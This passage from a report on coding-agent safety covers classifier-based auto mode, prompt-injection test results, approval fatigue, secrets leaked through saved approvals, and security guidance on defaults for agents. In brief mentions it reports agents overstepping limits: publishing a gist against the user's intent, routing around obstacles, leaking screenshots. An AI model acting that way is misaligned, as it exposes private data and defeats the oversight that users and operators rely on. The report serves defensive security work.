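The second look removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. This may be a good trade for ordinary coding, where a false alarm on one call in twelve would be very frustrating. The stricter setting could be acceptable for an agent that posts a few public comments a day. The 17% is based on about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

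In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The same mistake could easily lead to a disclosure. A developer who asks an agent to show reviewers the new billing page has agreed to share a picture with the reviewers, but not with everyone.

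Outside tests of later versions gave mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks with artificial cases, including data theft. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the classifier, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. The result is good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but weak evidence about the classifier, which had almost nothing left to catch.

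On 26 August, Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two variants succeeded in three of five and four of five. The samples are tiny, but a success rate above half is enough for an attacker. Willison (2026) adds in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few cases the classifier stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful program. The 72 scenarios didn't include this attack, so their clean result didn't measure resistance to it.

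Anthropic says the classifier is designed never to approve data exfiltration, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This protection works only if the classifier recognises the action as exfiltration. A developer's own exception can override some of the company's other blocking rules. Companies can set firmer limits through rules in their managed permission settings, which block an action before it reaches the classifier and which developers can't override. Acme could use such a rule to forbid `gh gist create` outright.

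### How carefully people approve

A person can notice things that a scanner can't, such as a familiar customer's name, but in practice people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how closely people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

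People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), however long the session had lasted.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have helped surprisingly little. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and let the other 110 through.

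These results come from the company that sells the classifier, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code. The commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a comment that mentions a customer may look normal. Someone reviewing such a comment might do better or worse than the testers, depending on whether they know the customer.

Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who keep manual approval may do riskier work, and the flagged sessions may not be typical of the rest.

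Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. About 48% have a standing rule that allows any command, or nearly any.

GitHub requires human approval less often, reserving it for irreversible changes by its agents. The Copilot coding agent can open a pull request but can't commit directly to a project's default branch. This protects the code, but a secret in a public pull request is exposed as soon as the agent opens it.

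### How saved approvals leaked secrets

In Claude Code, the approval prompt itself created a new way to leak passwords. On 6 November 2026, Apiiro reported 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, most of them in the file where Claude Code stores saved approvals. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains how they got there:

1. The agent proposes a command that contains a password, for example to look something up in a database.
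2. The user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".
3. Claude Code saves a rule in the project folder, in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`. The rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command, including the password.
4. Somebody, or the agent itself, commits the file with the rest of the project and pushes it to a public repository.

The user has agreed only to run a command on their own machine. The prompt does not mention GitHub, and weeks may pass before the file becomes public. Secrets also build up in the file. According to KIberblick, one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 under 500 bytes.

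Claude Code adds the file to the user's global Git ignore list to keep it private. That list stays on one computer, so it doesn't protect someone who clones the project elsewhere. It also has no effect once the file has been committed, so Git keeps tracking the file as Claude Code adds new approvals to it. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. This suggests that the agent often commits the file, but it doesn't show that those commits added the secrets.

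The total of 2,539 covers more than saved approvals:

| Where Apiiro found the secrets | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file only | 734 |
| Shared settings files and saved agent transcripts | 426 |

The last figure is the remainder of the 1,160 additional secrets in InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). InfoQ also mentions 1,122 secrets in local settings files, but 1,122 is the number of files. A secret can end up in a transcript without anyone approving anything, so the approval prompt can't account for the whole total.

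Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, and 1.1% of them contained a secret. These secrets included 379 database passwords and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service. Apiiro didn't test whether they still worked, although one company confirmed that its key had been live. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Git keeps old versions and other people may have copies, so deleting the file isn't enough. Apiiro advises changing every exposed password first.

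*Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, by the security company Lakera, had already described how choosing "allow always" saves the exact command. Lakera looked at about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found 428 that contained the settings file. Thirty-three of the files held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). That is about one in 13, a much higher share than Apiiro found on GitHub, though the two companies used different methods.

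Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands and that the team was looking into it. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes him as saying that the files must have been "manually created and checked in", because Claude Code adds the ones it creates to the ignore list. That doesn't fit well with the cases in which the ignore list has no effect. Cherny also recommended auto mode, which asks for approval less often. He replied "good catch" when a reader pointed out that auto mode can still ask about a sensitive command and save the answer.

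Newer models won't fix this, because Claude Code saves the command no matter which model wrote it. Apiiro reproduced the problem with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code writes the full command to a project file by default. Claude Code could instead save a general pattern, or scan the command for secrets before storing it.

### What an approval request should show

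To judge a post, a person needs to know what it contains and who will read it. A prompt that only asks whether the agent may call `add_issue_comment` gives neither. Suppose Acme's agent wants to answer a complaint about an invoice. A useful request would show:

| | Acme's request |
|---|---|
| Exact text | "This will be fixed in version 4.2. The same fault affected Lind Bakery, which owes €4,200." |
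| Sink | The customer's issue in `acme/app` |
| Visibility | Public: anyone on the internet |
| Sources read | The customer's issue, and a private thread in `acme/billing` |

The person approving a post has to see its raw text, because GitHub's normal display hides HTML comments. If the post includes an image, they should see the image and not just its file name. The program should post exactly what the person approved and ask again if the agent changes a word. Otherwise a hijacked agent could get approval for a harmless comment and then send a different one.

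The program should look up the repository's visibility on GitHub when it makes the request, because the agent might not know it and it may have changed since the last post.

The list of sources helps reviewers judge text that looks harmless. A reviewer who sees a private thread listed beside "Fixed in version 4.2" has a reason to check whether Acme has announced that version. A program can compile this list only if it records what the agent reads, as GitHub's gateway does. A list of 40 files would be little help, so the request could show only the sources that are less public than the sink.

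Fewer requests would also help people read them. Acme could ask for approval only when an agent that has read private data tries to post a public comment. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because plans give people more to disagree with, but they suggest that people don't approve everything out of habit.

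The approval should apply to only one post. A saved rule that lets the agent comment on `acme/app` without asking would also cover the next comment, which might name a different customer.

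## Default policies proposed in security guidance

If nobody configures an agent, it can post wherever its credentials and tools allow. Technology companies and government agencies have proposed narrower defaults, but they mostly write about attacks and risky actions in general and offer little guidance on what an agent may post publicly.

### Guidance from industry

OpenAI suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing the agent can do before a person or another system has to make an independent decision. Acme's triage agent has a maintainer's token and posts without review, so its maximum completed effect includes publishing customers' debts. If the agent could only draft replies, the worst it could do in a reply would be put a debt in a draft, which an employee could delete.

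OpenAI's checklist calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The check can be automated, since OpenAI also recommends fixed limits such as a spending threshold on payments. Every reply from Acme's agent goes to a customer, so each would need a check, but a program could check the routine ones.

A safe default can become unsafe if an update adds a write action to a read-only connector, so OpenAI advises companies to keep new actions switched off until the responsible owner has reviewed them. This precaution matters most for teams that enable tools in groups, because a supplier could add a publishing tool to a group the team has already approved.

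The Frontier Model Forum, which describes emerging practices rather than setting rules, recommends limiting an agent to only the actions and resources it needs, and asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its suggestions for an email agent include allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Acme's equivalent would be a list of permitted sinks. The Forum mainly discusses attacks, but notes that the same controls may prevent accidental harm when an agent misreads an ordinary request.

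The strictest wording comes from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls:

1. The agent can connect only to known-good network locations.
2. It can't write files outside its workspace.
3. It can't change its own configuration files, wherever they are.

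The last control protects the others, because an agent that can edit its settings can remove its own limits. NVIDIA's guidance would require users to make such edits by hand rather than approve the agent's. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, from May 2026, lists the same three controls as "non-negotiables" for developer teams.

The label "mandatory" is NVIDIA's own judgement, and the company tells readers to fit the controls to their own risk tolerance. Its guidance excludes harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, such as a comment that names a debtor, and treats it as the user's responsibility. The PixelLeak agents could have followed all three rules and still published their screenshots if GitHub had been listed as a known-good location.

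### Guidance from governments and standards bodies

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, which is stricter than the industry documents. Taken literally, this rules out Acme's plan to let its agent read billing records.

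For permitted tasks, the agencies recommend that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies suggest requiring approval where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress. A coding agent can make hundreds of web requests while it installs libraries, so approving each new destination would be more practical than approving each request.

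The agencies also want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from. This would help whoever approves a comment, but an agent could leave out a private thread it used, either by mistake or because it was hijacked. A gateway's record of what the agent read is more reliable.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published further interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations to deny network connections by default where possible, and to use allowlists or "service-aware proxies" for the connections an agent needs. A proxy that parses requests to GitHub could presumably distinguish reading an issue from posting a comment, which a list of domains can't do. The NCSC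 plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels: a person carries out the agent's suggestions, a person approves each step, or the agent acts alone. The more freely the agent acts, the stronger the controls should be. Acme's agent acts alone and reads billing records, so it would need strong controls.

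NIST, the US standards agency, offers general principles more than defaults for agents. Both OpenAI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre refer to its work on zero trust, in which a system checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval. The same problem can arise without an attacker, for example if someone makes a repository public while an agent is working in it. NIST has also started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

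OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. OpenAI cites it together with OWASP's entry on "excessive agency", which covers software with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. A team can use both to identify what might go wrong with an agent, but it still has to decide which posts to allow.

### How the documents compare

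Only NVIDIA calls any of its controls mandatory. Everything else in the table is advice, and none of these documents is a law.

| | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum | NVIDIA | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | NCSC, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Advice: keep sensitive data from unapproved destinations | Advice: limit what the agent can reach | Required: known-good locations only | Advice: human approval for egress | Advice: deny by default where possible |
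| External writes | Advice: independent check before contacting customers or changing records | Advice: only the actions the task needs | Silent on posts to permitted sites | Advice: no high-impact action without approval | Not mentioned |
| Public sinks | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Not mentioned |
| Sensitive content | Advice: limit both access and destinations | Advice: limit the private data the agent can reach | Advice: supply only the secrets the task needs | Advice: no sensitive tasks, plus data loss prevention | Advice: access only to what the task needs |
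| Human approval | Advice: when a task exceeds its scope, if policy requires it | Advice: for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Advice: each time an action would break the isolation rules | Advice: where mistakes are costly or hard to reverse | Advice: oversight of higher-risk activity |
| Logging | Advice: who asked, which agent, what it did, where, and the result | Advice: audit logs where appropriate | Silent | Advice: detailed logs that the agent can't edit | Advice: log and monitor activity |
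| Who may grant exceptions | Advice: whoever owns the policy or approval, preferably for a limited time | Advice: users grant and revoke permissions | Advice: the user, case by case, but never against the company's denylist | Advice: designers or operators set the approval rules | Not mentioned |

The main gap is in the row on public sinks. All five columns contain advice relevant to public posts, such as limiting access or checking risky actions, but none of it distinguishes a comment in a private repository from the same comment in a public one. A team could follow all of it and still have no rule against creating a public repository for screenshots.

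The agencies recommend data loss prevention, which is software that looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation. This is the closest they come to recommending a check on the post itself. They say the software should be tuned to the behaviour of agents, but they don't explain how it would recognise a fact with no fixed pattern, such as a customer's debt.

### Whether to refuse or ask

The NCSC favours refusing network connections by default. NVIDIA recommends "default-ask" for network connections, but elsewhere tells teams to assume "default-deny" for anything not on a list, with the user approving individual cases. NVIDIA's two policies are much the same, because both block the action until a person approves it. Under NVIDIA's guidance, only items on the company's denylist are refused outright, and neither the user nor the agent can override that list.

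The choice of default matters more when nobody is available to answer requests. A developer at a laptop can approve a new domain in seconds, but Acme's triage agent may run overnight. If the workflow approved unanswered requests, asking would be no safer than allowing everything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend configurations that fail safe, which suggests that unanswered requests should be denied.

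One argument for asking users to approve an agent's actions is that nobody can list every legitimate need in advance. OpenAI warns that controls which make ordinary work difficult can push users towards less governed tools. Agents also look for ways around obstacles, as PixelLeak showed. But users may stop reading the requests, a risk NVIDIA acknowledges. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests.

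The best default depends on how often a task needs the action. Refusing to create new public repositories makes sense because ordinary coding tasks rarely need them. A new library may well require access to an unfamiliar domain, so it makes sense to ask the developer, if present, before allowing it.

### Which public posts need approval

None of these documents requires a person to approve every public post. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the government agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Public comments are hard to classify this way because most are harmless, but nobody can recall the emails and copies of a harmful one. Depending on how strictly an organisation reads the guidance, it could therefore send every public comment to a person for approval, or almost none.

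Requiring human approval for every action is simple because it doesn't depend on labels or on predicting which comments could do harm. But a popular project may receive hundreds of issues a day, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The Forum questions whether people who click through requests provide real oversight or only the "illusion" of it. It also considers it impractical to review each output when many agents work in parallel.

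The data an agent has read is a better guide to whether an action needs approval than the type of action, since an agent that has seen only public text can't disclose a customer's debt. OpenAI partly supports this reasoning, warning that an agent that can both access sensitive data and send information externally could disclose that data. But none of the documents requires approval for a public post on the basis that the agent has read private data.

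### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed the "Agents Rule of Two" as a defence against prompt injection. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't run without supervision or some other reliable check. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar proposal based on Willison's "lethal trifecta".

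The rule works well for the attacks on GitHub agents, but less well for accidents:

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | External writes | May it run unsupervised under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acme's triage agent with the maintainer's token | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coding agent in Glow's PixelLeak test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Glow's test, the agent published screenshots of a private project without reading anything from an attacker. The agent had only two of the three properties, so the rule would have let it operate without supervision.

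Coding agents often also read web pages and other people's code, which gives them all three properties, so the rule would require supervision anyway. But that requirement would depend on text that had nothing to do with the accident, and an agent working only on its company's own code would still not require supervision.

A rule against accidental leaks would require a check whenever an agent has private data and can write to a place whose readers aren't entitled to see it. Meta's third property doesn't take into account who can read what the agent writes. For example, an agent that reads `acme/billing` and comments there counts as communicating externally, even though everyone who can read the comment can already see the data.

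### Whether instructions count as a control

The simplest default is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never reveal customer data". OpenAI writes that "instructions alone are a weak defense". Its example is a coding agent that finds instructions in a repository to install an unapproved library and switch off a security test. OpenAI wants the company's repository and library policies to block those changes even if the agent tries to make them.

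NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that prompt injection is possible because current models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and data. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends setting limits outside the agent's reasoning, where no text in the prompt can override them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners put more trust in instructions. Their best practices include explicit "do-not-do" rules and a clear order of priority among instructions. But they don't treat instructions as sufficient either, since they also recommend hard limits that the agent can't override.

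This argument is mostly about attackers, but in PixelLeak nobody was trying to talk the agents out of following their instructions. The agents were trying to do what the developers wanted, so an instruction to keep screenshots inside the private repository might have prevented many of the leaks. It would not have guaranteed that, though. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, published a gist against its user's intent. Teams should still write the instruction, since it takes almost no effort, but they shouldn't rely on it to stop an agent from posting.

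### What workflow authors write

*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, September 2026) shows what workflow authors tell their agents in practice, based on files written for GitHub Agentic Workflows. Each file begins with a configuration that sets triggers, permissions and tools, followed by text that gives the agent its instructions.

The researchers searched GitHub for workflows that its compiler had generated and kept those in repositories with at least 10 stars, a rough sign that other people find a project useful. They traced the workflows back to their source files and removed those that were empty or not in English. This left 1,248 files from 276 repositories. They drew a random sample of 294 and labelled the instructions in 288 by hand, often giving one file several labels. The other six couldn't be labelled.

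| What the instructions include | Share of the 288 files |
|---|---|
| Limits on files, repositories, actions or changes | 76.7% |
| Publishing the result as a new issue or discussion | 41.7% |
| Replying in an existing thread | 39.6% |
| Sandbox, network or permission restrictions | 13.9% |
| Defence against prompt injection | 9.4% |
| Handling of confidential information | 7.3% |

The 7.3% represents about 21 files whose instructions mention secrets, credentials, personal data or other sensitive information. Given the sample size, the share among all 1,248 files is probably between 5% and 11%. The other 93% may still be protected, because Khelifi and colleagues labelled only the instructions. A workflow with a narrow token and a strict list of outputs would count as having no confidentiality rule. They also didn't follow references to shared files, which might contain one.

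Some of these workflows may not need such a rule, because their agents can't read private data. The study doesn't report how many workflows could both read private data and post publicly, which would be a much better measure of the risk.

The labels also involved some judgement. The two people who labelled the files agreed on 84% of their decisions before discussing their differences. This figure covers all 42 labels together, so agreement on confidentiality alone could be higher or lower.

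One workflow in the study has a rule much like the one Acme needs. Its agent reviews contributions and may consider whether someone is a maintainer, but must never reveal that status in a public comment. GitHub's configuration can limit how many comments the agent posts and where, but it has no setting for this kind of rule. The author could have withheld the information from the agent or added a custom check, but an instruction was the easiest option.

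Other limits are easy to enforce. The instructions for a workflow in Microsoft's `dotnet/aspnetcore` repository limit the agent to one comment, and the workflow's configuration sets the same maximum. Khelifi and colleagues recommend putting firm limits in the configuration and using the instructions to explain conditions and expectations. If a rule appears in both places, the workflow's author has to keep the two versions consistent.

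A triage workflow in `kubestellar/console` comes close to a good default. Its instructions forbid comments, and its configuration allows only labels, up to three. It also stops GitHub from opening an issue after a failed run. But the workflow file also grants write access to issues. If the agent's own job gets that permission, the agent could bypass the write job and post a comment from the command line.

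Defaults can spread when projects share workflows. Of the 365 projects in the initial sample, 108 (29.6%) used at least one workflow defined in another repository, so a shared template's defaults could protect or expose many projects. Khelifi and colleagues advise developers to treat a shared workflow like any other outside dependency and to check for changes in its permissions or outputs before adopting a new version.

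### A default policy for Acme's triage agent

The policy below would apply until someone at Acme deliberately changes it. The last column marks where a rule goes beyond the published guidance.

| Default rule | Supporting guidance | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read `acme/app` and no private repositories. | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners: minimum access and no sensitive tasks | The choice of repository |
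| It can add labels and post one comment on the issue that started the run. | Frontier Model Forum: only the actions the task needs | The limit of one comment |
| It can't create repositories or gists, or post anywhere else. | The same advice on necessary actions | The specific bans, since the guidance has no rule for public sinks |
| A separate program checks each reply before posting it. | OpenAI: an independent check before contacting customers | Using a program for routine replies |
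| The agent can connect only to listed network destinations, and an unanswered request counts as a refusal. | NVIDIA: known-good locations only | The rule on unanswered requests |
| If the agent isn't sure whether it may publish something, it posts nothing and refers the issue to a maintainer. | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners: stop and escalate | None |
| If Acme later gives it private data, a person approves the exact text of each public comment. | Frontier Model Forum: confirmation of high-stakes actions | Using private data as the trigger |
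| Each approval covers one post, and the system never saves it as a standing rule. | NVIDIA: fresh approval for each exception to isolation | Extending this rule to comments |
| Only the billing team can allow billing information to leave `acme/billing`. | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners: people, not the agent, set the approval rules | The choice of team |
| A private log records the request, the sources read, the destination, any approval and the result, and the agent can't edit it. | OpenAI: minimum log contents; Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners: no write access to logs | Keeping the log private |
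| The instructions repeat these rules, but the configuration and credentials enforce them wherever possible. | Khelifi and colleagues: firm limits belong in the configuration | None |

Under this policy, a customer's report of a wrong total gets a label and a short public reply. If the cause is in the billing code, an employee has to find it, so the customer may wait longer for an explanation. A list of known faults without customers' names would help, but the agent would need approval for comments based on it until Acme decided the list could be public.
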